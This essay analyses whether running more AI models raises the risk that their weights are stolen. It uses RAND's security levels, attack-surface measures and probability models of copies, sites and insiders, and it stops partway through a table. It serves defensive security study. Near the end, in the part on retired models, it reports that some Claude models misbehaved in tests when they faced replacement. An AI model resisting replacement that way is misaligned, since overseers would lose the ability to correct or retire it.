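# Does Running More AI Models Raise the Risk of Weight Theft?

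## What counts as a model, a copy and a deployment

The weights of an AI model are the learned numbers that encode what the model can do. The largest models' weights fill terabytes of storage, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The companies that train the most capable models ("labs") mostly keep the weights secret and sell access to the models over the internet. Weight theft means copying the weights without permission. One argument in AI security is that theft becomes more likely as a lab maintains more models, because each additional model or deployment adds places where a thief could reach the weights. Whether this is right depends a lot on whether one counts models, copies or deployments.

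A thief who gets the weights avoids the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief also needs the model's architecture (its structural design), but RAND thinks a thief might infer that from the weights.

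Theft also puts a model beyond the lab's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that thieves could strip the protections from the most capable models and would not face the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that keeps a lab careful. A lab can close an abusive customer's account, but it cannot recall a copied file. RAND knew of at least one leading model, arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly by 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which counts confirmed thefts, found none publicly documented as of December 2025.

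Distillation is a different kind of loss, in which an outsider sends a model many questions and trains a new model on the answers. This copies the model's abilities without touching its weights. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies said in September 2026 that six AI firms based in China had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. RAND lists distillation among the attacks it considers because its scope extends to "mimicry" of the weights. But distillation needs only a working public interface, so the number of places where the weights are stored doesn't affect it.

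### From one training run to many files

A lab trains a model over weeks or months and saves versions of its weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Engineers make variants of a checkpoint by training it further for a specific purpose, compressing it to run on cheaper hardware, or giving it different safeguards. Each variant has its own file of weights, though a thief would usually value it about as highly as the model it came from.

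A copy is one stored or loaded instance of a given set of weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights inside the memory of AI chips, describes how a service loads the weights into that memory when it starts and keeps them there for as long as it runs. Every running instance therefore counts as a copy, in addition to the file on disk. An attacker might reach that copy through the chip's memory, the unencrypted link between the chip and its host computer, or the management network that neighbouring machines share.

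The host is the organisation whose machines hold the weights, whether that is the lab, a cloud company or a customer. A deployment is a model running for users on a particular host and through a particular interface. The same variant offered through two cloud companies counts as two deployments.

It makes sense to count weights this way because they are discrete files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with a lab's research know-how, which sits in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A lab can gather its weights onto a few secured servers, which it cannot do with what its researchers know.

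### One lab, several totals

A hypothetical lab has six models and serves each in two variants, one standard and one compressed. It owns no data centres and rents capacity from three cloud companies, which run the models in twenty data centres in total. Each cloud company offers every variant through one interface. Each data centre stores one copy of every variant, and user demand keeps 12,000 instances running at any moment.

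The table shows the lab's totals, then how they differ when one thing changes at a time and demand stays the same. The fourth cloud company adds five data centres.

| What one counts | At the start | Seventh model added | Fourth cloud company added | Five models retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 6 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Variants | 12 | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Deployments | 36 | 42 | 48 | 6 |
| Hosts | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
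| Stored copies | 240 | 280 | 300 | 40 |
| Loaded copies | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |

"The number of models" could mean 6, 12, 36, 240 or 12,000, depending on who is speaking. These totals can also change independently. A fourth cloud company adds more stored copies than a seventh model does, and it brings in another organisation with its own staff and weak spots, but the number of models stays at six. Retiring five models removes most of the stored copies but none of the hosts. The number of loaded copies depends on demand, so as users of the retired models move to the remaining one, the lab runs more instances of it. (This is a simplification, since a larger model needs more chips per instance.) The table also leaves out checkpoints. If the lab kept ten from each training run, it would have to guard another sixty files that customers never use.

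The table also leaves out the people with access to the weights, who may matter more than any item it lists. Some experts RAND consulted insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

### Why a raw count is a poor measure

Security specialists describe exposure in terms of attack surface. In its glossary, the US standards agency NIST defines this as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, affect the system or "extract data from" it. Extraction matters most for weights, since a thief has to get the files out as well as get in. A "point of compromise" is a narrower term for one machine, account, person or piece of software whose failure would expose the weights or bring an attacker closer to them.

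The attempt to put a number on attack surface began with Microsoft's Windows. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed counting a system's "attack opportunities" instead of its known bugs, so as to tell whether one version was more open to attack than another. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, turned the idea into a formal procedure. They list the pieces of code through which data enters or leaves a program, the channels it opens to the outside, and the stored data that an attacker could use to pass something in or out. Then they weight each item by a ratio:

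contribution = damage an attacker could do with the item ÷ effort needed to gain access to it

They add up the contributions of code, channels and data separately to get three totals. They call simply counting the items "naive" and "misleading" because it treats all of them as equal. Courier, a mail server they used as a test case, had 74 file entries that required administrator rights and 53 open to any account on the machine. With effort set at 5 for the first group and 1 for the second, the protected entries contributed 14.8 points and the open ones contributed 53.

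The weights in this method are a matter of judgement, and they can decide the result. Manadhata and colleagues compared two file-transfer programs with almost the same number of entry and exit points, 107 and 109. Which program had the larger attack surface depended on how far apart they scored the levels of privilege and access. For two mail servers with 147 and 239 points, the larger count gave the larger attack surface under nearly every scoring they tried. Two pairs of server programs are weak evidence about AI labs, but they suggest that a small difference in counts, such as an increase from 240 stored copies to 280, means little until one knows what the extra items are, while a large difference is harder to dismiss.

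In Manadhata and colleagues' account, a larger attack surface means that an attacker could exploit whatever flaws exist with less effort or to greater effect, not that there are more flaws. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) adds that shrinking the surface need not improve security. For example, uninstalling a security program removes some code an attacker could target, but also removes the protection. Adding up the parts also ignores how they connect. A burglar can choose between two doors into the same room but must get through both if one is behind the other, yet the count is two either way. Finally, many copies can share one weakness. If a single master credential opens all 240 stored copies, its theft exposes all of them at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

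### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* is the main public framework for judging how well a lab protects its weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It identifies 38 attack vectors, or methods of attack, in nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing the security system, using attacks specific to AI, reaching protected data or networks by unusual routes, gaining physical access, attacking supply chains, and using human intelligence (bribery, extortion, planted job candidates). RAND found real-world precedents for the vast majority of these vectors.

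These 38 are kinds of attack, so a lab with one model faces much the same list as a lab with sixty. More copies and hosts give an attacker more places to try each kind. One entry is directly about the number of copies, since it covers additional, less secure copies of sensitive data.

RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, for a system able to stop attackers at that capacity.

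| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, ordinary cloud security |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on personal devices |
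| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Fewer people with access, interfaces that hinder copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Confidential computing, output limits built into hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A fully isolated network for weights not in production use |

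Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data encrypted or isolated during use, so the machine's operator cannot read it. An output limit caps how much data may leave the systems that hold the weights.

RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop all or most of the attackers defined for its level, but that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. It judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. The table's rows for the lower levels are therefore better supported than its last two.

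The framework also separates five environments in which a lab has to protect a model:

- training, where the weights first come into being;
- research, where staff fine-tune and study large trained models;
- internal deployment, where the lab uses the model for its own work;
- public API deployment, where outside customers send requests to the model through a programming interface and receive only its outputs;
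- on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model independently.

One model can be in all five at once. A lab with a single model and several on-premises customers may have more hosts to protect than the invented lab with six. The framework excludes models whose weights are already public, because RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of something anyone can download.

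### The argument in three claims

With the terms fixed, the argument that more models bring more theft risk comes apart into three claims:

1. More deployments mean more ways to reach the weights.
2. Spending on security cannot fully offset the extra ways in.
3. Theft risk therefore rises with the number of models a lab maintains.

The claim about deployments appears to have some support. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, describes deployment as the stage that exposes a model to new risks, because the model now connects to outside infrastructure and networks. This suggests that a deployed model is easier to steal than one the lab keeps to itself. It does not establish whether a seventh deployed model adds as much risk as the first, especially if it runs on the same machines under the same controls. The claim about spending can be argued either way, since a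 lab that earns more from more models can also pay for better protection, and some protections cover every model at once.

Even if both of those hold, the conclusion also depends on deployments, copies, hosts and people with access all growing with the number of models. But the invented lab could retire five of its six models and still have three hosts and 12,000 loaded copies.

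## How the chance of theft grows with the number of ways in

The claim that more deployments mean more ways to reach the weights doesn't specify how much risk each deployment adds. A short calculation gives one answer, and it is the strongest support for the overall argument.

Suppose a lab keeps its weights at n sites, where a site is any place from which a thief could copy them, such as a data centre or a customer's server room. Each site has the same chance p of losing the weights in a given year. Suppose also that the sites are independent, meaning that a failure at one makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. A single site then gets through the year safely with chance 1 − p. The chance that all of them do is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. A thief needs only one site to fail, so:

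chance of at least one theft in a year = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1%, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1% for one site, 9.6% for ten and 39.5% for fifty. These numbers are illustrative, since there are too few known thefts for anyone to measure p, but the argument doesn't depend on its exact value. The total risk can also be high without any site being badly run, since each of the fifty sites in this example has a 99% chance of a year without a theft. Each new site adds slightly less risk than the one before (0.99 percentage points for the second and 0.61 for the fiftieth), but when p is small, it takes many sites for this slowdown to matter.

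Security teams already use this formula for software flaws. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, has a system called EPSS for predicting which flaws attackers will exploit. Its guide, *What is EPSS?*, gives the example of an organisation with 100 flaws that each have a 5% chance of exploitation. The chance that attackers exploit at least one of them is 99.4%.

The same arithmetic applies over time. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) combines a flaw's chances of exploitation over successive 30-day periods. For one flaw in a WordPress plugin, the chance was never above 16% in any single period, but it was 70% over twenty periods together. For a lab, one site that stays open for ten years has the same 9.6% chance of theft as ten sites open for one year, if p stays at 1%. The risk therefore depends on how long a lab keeps an old model's weights online as well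 as on how many models it has.

The formula's result depends on what n counts. The invented lab with six models had 3 hosts, 36 deployments and 240 stored copies. Assigning 1% to each host gives 3.0%, assigning it to each deployment gives 30.4%, and assigning it to each stored copy gives 91.0%. The lab is the same in all three cases, so 1% can't be the right figure for hosts, deployments and copies alike. Anyone who applies the formula to a large count needs a reason to think that each extra item adds its own separate risk.

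### Routes that overlap

RAND comes close to the formula when it says that distinct attack vectors "can often act as independent paths toward reaching the weights". Its example is a system with comprehensive security whose owner has also left less secure copies of the weights elsewhere. "Independent" here seems to mean that each path is enough on its own. For example, blocking software exploits doesn't stop a bribed employee from stealing the weights. This supports the formula's assumption that one failure is enough, but the formula also assumes that failures are statistically independent, which RAND doesn't assert.

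Researchers who calculate the risk of a network break-in often assume statistical independence anyway. *Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2016) does so when it combines several flaws on one machine into a single probability. *FASHION* (2019), a paper on configuring networks, acknowledges that attack paths often overlap and so may not be independent, but says researchers assume independence because correlated probabilities are much harder to work with.

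Singhal and Ou (2011), in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, describe a small network in which an attacker at an office workstation wants full control of a database server. The attacker has three routes, two through a file server and one directly to the database. All three end with the attacker exploiting the same programming error on the database server to gain full privileges, so fixing that error blocks all of them. Singhal and Ou conclude that one can't determine a network's security by counting its flaws.

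Miranda, Banjar and colleagues (2026), in *An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs with a Case Study*, estimate the chance of compromise in a larger example, a Siemens network design for water treatment plants. They multiply the chances of the steps along each path, since the attacker has to complete every step, and then combine the paths as in the formula above. The number of paths was a poor guide to the chance of compromise. Two devices with 15 paths each had chances of 9.5% and 99.999%. An energy management program with 13 paths had a higher chance (98.8%) than a communications module with 15 (28.1%), because the paths to the program were shorter and ended in a flaw that attackers were more likely to exploit.

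The 28.1% is itself too high because the calculation treats the 15 paths to the communications module as independent. All 15 end in the same flaw, to which Miranda and colleagues assign a 4.1% chance of exploitation, and the calculation counts each path as a new chance to exploit it. If the attacker can't exploit that flaw, no path works, so the true total can't exceed 4.1%.

### Failures that expose every site at once

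AI labs have many such shared steps, and good security practice adds more. RAND's recommended measures include single sign-on (one login for many systems) at SL1 and a key management system that holds all encryption keys at SL2. At SL3, authorised users reach the weights only through software designed to make copying harder. A lab would normally run the same login system, key store and serving code at every site, and some administrators would look after all the sites. Each shared step makes the individual sites safer, but a thief who defeats one may be able to reach every copy.

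The sites also share software that the lab didn't write. RAND distinguishes flaws specific to one target from flaws in widely used software, which well-resourced attackers seek out because they can reuse them. The WannaCry ransomware, which RAND gives as an example of the widespread kind, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. If fifty data centres run the same vulnerable program, an attacker who knows the flaw can try it at all of them instead of finding a separate flaw for each.

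Flaws and systems like these are sources of common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the nuclear industry led the development of methods for analysing them. Jones (2025), of NASA's Ames Research Center, lists external events and shared vulnerabilities as possible causes.

To include them in the calculation, let c be the yearly chance of a shared failure that exposes every site, and let q be the chance that a given site fails for reasons of its own. The lab avoids theft only if the shared failure doesn't happen and every site also holds, so:

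chance of at least one theft in a year = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)^n

If c is 5% and q is 0.1%, going from one site to fifty raises the risk only from 5.1% to 9.6%. An analyst who examined each site separately would put the risk at 5.1% for each. Using that figure in the simple formula would give 92.7% for fifty sites, nearly ten times the correct figure.

The size of the error depends on how much of each site's risk is shared. The beta-factor model, which Rausand and Lundteigen cover, splits a component's failures into shared and separate fractions. In the table, each site's total risk stays at about 1% and only the split changes.

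| Share of each site's risk that has a common cause | One site | Ten sites | Fifty sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| Half | 1.0% | 5.4% | 22.6% |
| Nine-tenths | 1.0% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| All | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Shared weaknesses lower the total chance of theft because a lab suffers a theft if any one copy of its weights gets out. If each of two copies has a 1% chance of being stolen, the chance of a theft is about 2% when the copies are independent and 1% when they are always stolen together. Engineers usually worry about shared weaknesses because these can defeat backups. A power plant with two pumps, for example, loses its cooling only if both fail. If each pump has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing cooling is 0.01% when the pumps are independent and 1% when they always fail together. The same worry applies to layers of defence around a single copy,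 because a thief has to get through all of them. This is presumably why RAND asks for independent security layers: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

Common causes weaken the argument that more sites mean more risk, but they don't refute it. If each site's own risk q is 1% instead of 0.1%, fifty sites bring the total risk to 42.5%, including the shared 5%. The shared risk c may also grow with the number of sites n. If each new site needs another administrator with the master credential, or another machine on which someone could steal it, the shared system has more points of compromise. The formula treats c as fixed, which is fair for a flaw in the serving code but less fair for a credential that more people hold as sites are added.

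The chance that every site holds can also be calculated exactly, without assuming that the sites are independent. It is the chance that the first site holds, multiplied by the chance that the second holds given that the first did, and so on through the list. (Mell and Spring derive their measure this way, with 30-day periods in place of sites.) A new site therefore adds only the chance that it fails in a year when every other site holds. That chance could be very small for a data centre that runs the lab's standard software under the lab's usual administrators. It is probably much larger for a customer's server room with its own staff and login system.

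### One neglected site

The formula also assumes that every site has the same chance of failure. When the chances differ, the total chance that at least one site fails is 1 minus the product of each site's chance of not failing. Nine sites at 0.1% each give a total of 0.9%. Adding a tenth, neglected site at 5% raises the total to 5.9%.

At these values, the quality of the worst site matters far more than the number of sites. One neglected site adds about as much risk as fifty well-run ones. Closing eight of the lab's nine good sites and keeping the bad one would lower the risk only to 5.1%, while keeping all ten and bringing the bad one up to the standard of the rest would lower it to 1.0%. This comparison leaves out the cost of improving the bad site, since p depends on spending.

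The least secure site may not appear on anyone's list. The breach of LastPass, which stores people's passwords, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. RAND notes that a patch had been available for more than two years. A count of the company's servers would not have included that computer. Similarly, RAND says the most important concern at SL2 is to leave no "blind spots".

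The number of sites also matters because a lab with more sites has more chances to neglect one. If each site has a 2% chance of falling into neglect, the chance that at least one does is 18% for ten sites and 64% for fifty. This calculation applies the simple formula for theft to neglect, so the same caution about independence applies. A lab that audits all its sites centrally might neglect none of them, or might miss the same problem everywhere. Still, I think this is a more realistic account of why the number of sites matters than one in which fifty equally well-run sites each fail at random.

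### How attackers choose

Unlike pumps, which fail at random, thieves pick their targets, so p depends on who is trying and what else they could attack. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* argues that ordinary internet users can't all be facing an attacker who keeps going until something works, against whom they would have to block every possible attack. There are two billion users, so even two million attackers would each have a thousand to deal with. Attackers who want money also need the average gain from an attack to exceed its cost, including the cost of finding a victim worth attacking. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. Knowing the name might open one account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than it earned.

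AI labs can't count on attackers overlooking them, because there are few labs, they are well known, and their weights are worth a lot of effort to steal. RAND explains why SL3 concentrates on aggressively reducing the attack surface by quoting the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that "the attack surface is the vulnerability" and that finding a bug in it is "just a detail". If Dowd is right, a lab that expects persistent attackers can't take much comfort from having no known flaws at a site, because a patient attacker will find one.

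Dowd's remark supports having less to attack, but it doesn't show that each additional site matters more against a stronger attacker. If p is 50%, five sites already give a 97% risk, so more sites can add almost nothing. If p is close to zero, as it might be for an amateur facing a well-defended lab, fifty sites are nearly as safe as one. The number of sites matters most against attackers in between, who would probably fail at any one site but might well succeed at one of many.

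An attacker with limited time or money can't try every site. If the attacker can try only three and can't tell which are weak, the chance of success at p = 1% is 3.0%, whether the lab has ten sites or fifty. Adding sites helps this attacker only if at least one of them is visibly weaker than the rest.

Cheaper attacks make this distinction less clear. lucavauda's *Failure got cheap* summarises a 2025 paper in which Carlini and colleagues argue that language models cut the cost of finding and exploiting flaws. More targets then become worth attacking, such as thousands of niche applications. The same reasoning would apply to a lab's obscure sites, such as a server with old checkpoints. An attacker who could once afford three attempts might now afford thirty. If each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the thirty succeeds is 26%.

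RAND's estimates need the same adjustment for repeated attempts. Its experts scored how likely a single operation is to carry out each kind of attack, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success is higher if many attempts are likely. It describes the leading state agencies at OC4 as able to run more than 100 operations a year, though not all against one lab. Even at a lab with only one site, 100 independent attempts with a 1% chance of success each would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But attempts on the same site are rarely independent. RAND's scores partly reflect whether the flaw an attack relies on exists in the target, and if it doesn't, every attempt to exploit it will fail.

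Attackers also respond to repairs. Böhme and Moore (2010) model a contest in which the attacker takes the cheapest route, the defender closes it, and the attacker moves to the next cheapest. They give the example of British banks replacing card signatures with PINs, after which fraud in shops fell but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the card rose sharply. In the ten-site example, repairing the neglected site may not lower the risk all the way to 1.0%, because whoever would have attacked it may try the other nine.

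Böhme and Moore find that a defender who is unsure which route is weakest can do well by protecting less at first and fixing whatever weaknesses attackers reveal. In their numerical example, a successful attack costs $25,000 against an asset worth $1 million, so the defender can afford to learn from a few losses. This strategy is a poor one for protecting weights, because a lab can't get stolen weights back and a single theft may wipe out most of the value it was protecting.

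### Some model or a particular model

So far, "theft" has meant the loss of any weights. The chance that a thief gets at least one of a lab's models can differ a lot from the chance that the thief gets a particular model, which we'll call model A. The table uses the simple formula and assumes that each site independently has a 1% chance of a break-in, and that a thief who breaks into a site takes everything there.

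| Arrangement | Chance of losing at least one model | Chance of losing model A |
|---|---|---|
| Model A alone, at one site | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Ten models, each at its own site | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Ten models, all at the same single site | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Model A alone, copied to ten sites | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Ten models, all copied to each of ten sites | 9.6% | 9.6% |

Adding nine models at nine new sites raises the chance that at least one model is stolen, but not the chance that model A is stolen. Copying model A to nine new sites does raise the chance that model A is stolen. Putting nine more models on an existing site changes neither chance, although a successful thief would get ten models instead of one. Which chance a lab should care about depends on how much the models differ in value. If one is far more dangerous than the others, its own risk matters most, but if they are close substitutes,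 the chance of losing any of them matters more because each loss is about equally bad.

Each of the hypothetical lab's twenty data centres held every variant. If each data centre had an independent 1% chance of a theft in a year, the lab's overall chance would be 18.2%. Adding a seventh model to the same machines would not change that figure, and neither would retiring five of the six models while keeping all twenty data centres open. Adding a fourth cloud company with five more data centres would raise the chance to 22.2% for every model.

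Common causes bring the chance of losing a particular model closer to the chance of losing at least one. Suppose ten models are at ten separate sites, with the earlier shared risk of 5% and a separate risk of 0.1% per site. The chance of losing model A is 5.1%, and the chance of losing at least one model is only 5.9%. If each site instead had an independent risk of 5.1%, the chance of losing at least one would be 40.7%. The average number of models lost per year is about 0.5 in both cases. Thefts are rarer with the shared risk, but they usually take all ten models instead of one.

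Model A stays as safe as before only if a break-in at another model's site doesn't help the thief reach model A. In the water treatment plant that Miranda and colleagues studied, an intruder who got through the outer firewall could compromise a buffer zone but not the controllers behind it. After they introduced a configuration error in the inner firewall, the intruder could also reach the controllers. A lab that runs a minor model on a poorly guarded server has the same problem if that server connects to the systems that hold model A. The minor model then raises the risk that model A is stolen, even though no new copy of model A exists.

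## Extra copies inside and outside the lab, and the leaks on record

In the earlier arithmetic, one neglected site added about as much risk as fifty well-run ones. At an AI lab, the neglected site may well be a copy of the weights that nobody looks after. Ordinary engineering work produces many weight files besides the ones used to serve customers, and some of the people who hold weights don't work for the lab.

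### How one model becomes many files

Copies of the weights start to accumulate during training. Long training runs sometimes crash, so engineers save checkpoints and restart from the latest one. They often keep older checkpoints too, to compare the model at different stages or to build a new variant from an earlier point. If the lab backs up the storage that holds these files, it has a second set somewhere else.

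Researchers also make copies. Someone studying how a model works internally needs to read its weights, and the easiest way is to put a copy on the research team's own server. Compressed versions add more copies, and their smaller size makes them easier to steal. A terabyte of weights at 16 bits each shrinks to 250 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. RAND notes that 4-bit versions perform decently and advises labs to assume that a thief might take only 4 bits of each weight.

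Safety testing can create copies as well. Labs that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary set of rules for developers of general-purpose AI, agree to give outside evaluators free access to a model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Neither duty applies if the model is no riskier than one the lab has already assessed. A lab can provide this access through an API, on hardware it supplies, or on the evaluator's premises. An API leaves the weights where they are, but the other two options may put a copy in someone else's building.

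Suppose the invented lab with six models keeps ten checkpoints from each training run and one backup of each checkpoint. Suppose also that three research teams each have a copy of every model, and that the lab keeps one version of each model without safeguards for evaluators to use. The lab then has 144 files that customers never use, on top of the 240 stored copies in data centres. A seventh model would add another 24. The number of models therefore matters more here than it did for hosts or loaded copies, because every training run produces its own set of files, which remain after the model is retired unless someone deletes them.

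### Copies that escape notice

One of RAND's 38 attack vectors is "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". Some of these copies are made on purpose, such as backups, but the security staff either don't know about them or haven't invested in protecting them. Others survive by accident, when a researcher forgets to delete a temporary copy or files stay behind after training, and then nobody knows they exist.

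Copies like these can go unnoticed for a long time because nobody depends on them, whereas customers complain if a copy that serves them goes down. The server holding a forgotten checkpoint may also stop getting security updates when its owner changes teams.

The ride-hailing company Uber lost user data through copies of this kind. It had backups of its user databases in a nonproduction environment, which engineers use for development and testing instead of for serving customers. This environment was less secure than the one holding the main databases, and attackers exploited it.

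RAND also describes how Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023 through an access token that opened up more data than intended. The data included backups of employees' workstations, which contained passwords and keys. A backup like that could help a thief reach a lab's weights even if it contained no weights.

RAND's examples for this vector are all ordinary data breaches, but unlike most data, weights are very large, which RAND expects to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor. A customer database might fit on a memory stick, but a terabyte of weights takes up noticeable space and takes time to move. A lab could probably find many of its stray copies by searching for very large files, though this would work less well for compressed versions, weights split into many small files, and drives that aren't connected to the network.

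### RAND's rules for copies

A lab at SL1, the lowest of RAND's security levels, does little about stray copies of its weights. It trusts employees to keep sensitive data on company devices, networks and cloud accounts, and it may keep some weights outside its main cloud storage. A copy on a researcher's work laptop would be allowed at this level.

That copy would break the rules at SL2, which allows weights only on servers with built-in encryption and access control. The lab must also either block people from making such copies or regularly search its network for them. According to RAND, many other forms of security depend on first gathering all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems. But SL2 doesn't try to stop insiders, and the entire relevant development team may still have access to the weights.

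At SL3, the lab moves from finding stray copies to preventing them. It keeps its weights in a small number of centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and production, and employees can't make another copy on their own. If the lab needs a new full copy, for example to open a data centre, several people must approve it, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. They approve a fixed number of copies, and the lab monitors and records the copying. When the invented lab took on a fourth cloud company with five data centres, it would have needed approval for 60 new copies.

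Researchers who used to work on their own copies would instead work on the central ones, in one of three ways:

- They can use functions that the security team has reviewed and judged hard to abuse for extracting the weights.
- They can run any code they like in a secure environment that limits how much data comes out.
- They can work freely on an isolated computer or network, in a room that nobody may take storage devices into or out of.

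RAND acknowledges that these rules exclude many existing tools and practices that give full access to the weights, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how models work internally). A lab that adopted SL3 would have to rebuild some of those tools or do that research in the isolated room, which would slow down some work, including safety research.

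Higher security levels set stricter conditions for each copy but don't limit the number of copies. A lab at SL4 may have several protected setups, each with its own copy, as long as each setup is physically separate from the outside world and has tightly managed connections. At SL5, every copy that isn't in production use must be on a completely isolated network.

As one of the SL3 measures, a lab can put a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has access to, and set an alarm to go off if anyone opens it. The decoy would add to a count of files that look like weights, although it is there to catch thieves. RAND notes that such traps are controversial and that many experts believe they don't work.

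### How many people should be able to make copies

Every rule about copies depends on the people who can override it, so it matters how many people have authorised access. RAND's experts disagree about cutting that number to the low tens.

The case for authorising only a small number of people is partly arithmetic. Suppose each authorised person has a 0.1% chance per year of letting the weights out, whether through bribery, extortion or a stolen password. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one person does so in a given year is 2.0% for 20 people, 9.5% for 100 and 63.2% for 1,000. The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. They disagreed about how much reducing that risk would hamper a lab, since a lab that locks most of its researchers and engineers out of its models will work more slowly.

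RAND's SL3 benchmark is a compromise that sets different limits for different kinds of access:

| Kind of access at SL3 | Most people allowed |
|---|---|
| Running any code on the weights, with a limit on what comes out | 100 |
| Working directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 |
| Making copies of the weights | 20 |

The number of people who can copy the weights is roughly in the low tens, as some experts wanted, but the numbers with the other two kinds of access are not. Whether this is enough depends on how well the restrictions work. The 100 people in the first row add little to the risk of theft if they really can't get the weights out, but if the output limit has a flaw, any of them might steal the weights or have their account taken over by a thief. RAND thinks restricted access of this kind can significantly ease the conflict between security and productivity.

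A lab may also undercount the people who can copy its weights if it counts only researchers. Experts told RAND that even in systems with several layers of protection, certain people can have emergency "break glass" access, for instance to all of the encryption keys. These people may work in the legal department or in the team that keeps the servers running, and some know little about technology, which could make them the easiest targets.

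### The EU's register of storage places

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* includes many of the same measures. Labs that sign it agree to keep "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations" where they store weights they haven't published. They also agree to control access to all of those devices, with an alert if someone copies weights to a device the lab doesn't manage. They must limit how many people have direct access, though the Code gives no figure, and recheck who is authorised at least every six months.

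A register works well for copies that people make on purpose, because it gives the security team a list to work from. It works less well for accidental copies, since nobody registers a checkpoint they have forgotten, and an alert triggered by copying won't find a copy someone made the year before. The lab would still need the searches that RAND recommends at SL2. The register is also worth stealing. An attacker with the resources for only three attempts gains a lot from a list of every place where the weights are, especially if it shows which places are unusual.

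The European Commission says the chapter containing these rules is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Even those companies don't have to sign. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the Commission was due to start enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026. A lab that signs may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective if it justifies the change in a report to the EU's AI Office. The report must also explain how far the lab's security follows relevant guidance, and the Code mentions RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* as an example.

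### Retired models

The Code's security duties for a model last until the lab publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Deletion is the surest way to stop an old model from being a liability, but at least one lab has promised not to delete its old models.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of any model it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include the interests of users who value a particular model, research on past models, and the more speculative possibility that models have welfare. Anthropic also reports that some Claude models misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

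Anthropic says it has to retire some models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available to the public grow roughly in line with the number in service, but it describes preserving their weights as a "small and low-cost first step". Cost therefore limits how many models a lab serves at once, but hardly limits how many it stores. If a lab released five models a year for ten years and kept them all, it would have fifty sets of weights to guard, even if it never served more than six at a time.

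Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives the first full example. The company retired that model on January 5, 2026, and again cited the cost and complexity of public access. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator thezvi wrote that the steps went beyond anything he had seen at other labs. Other labs may well keep their old weights without promising to, since storage is cheap and a deleted model cannot be recovered.

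The risk a retired model adds depends mostly on where the lab puts it. The table uses the invented lab from earlier, whose twenty data centres each have an independent 1% chance of a theft per year. The lab keeps its newest model in service and must decide what to do with the other five. In this example, the chance of a theft per year is 0.1% for an offline store and 5% for a neglected server.

| What the lab does with its five older models | Chance of losing a particular older model | Chance of losing at least one model |
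|---|---|---|
| Keeps them in service at all twenty data centres | 18.2% | 18.2% |
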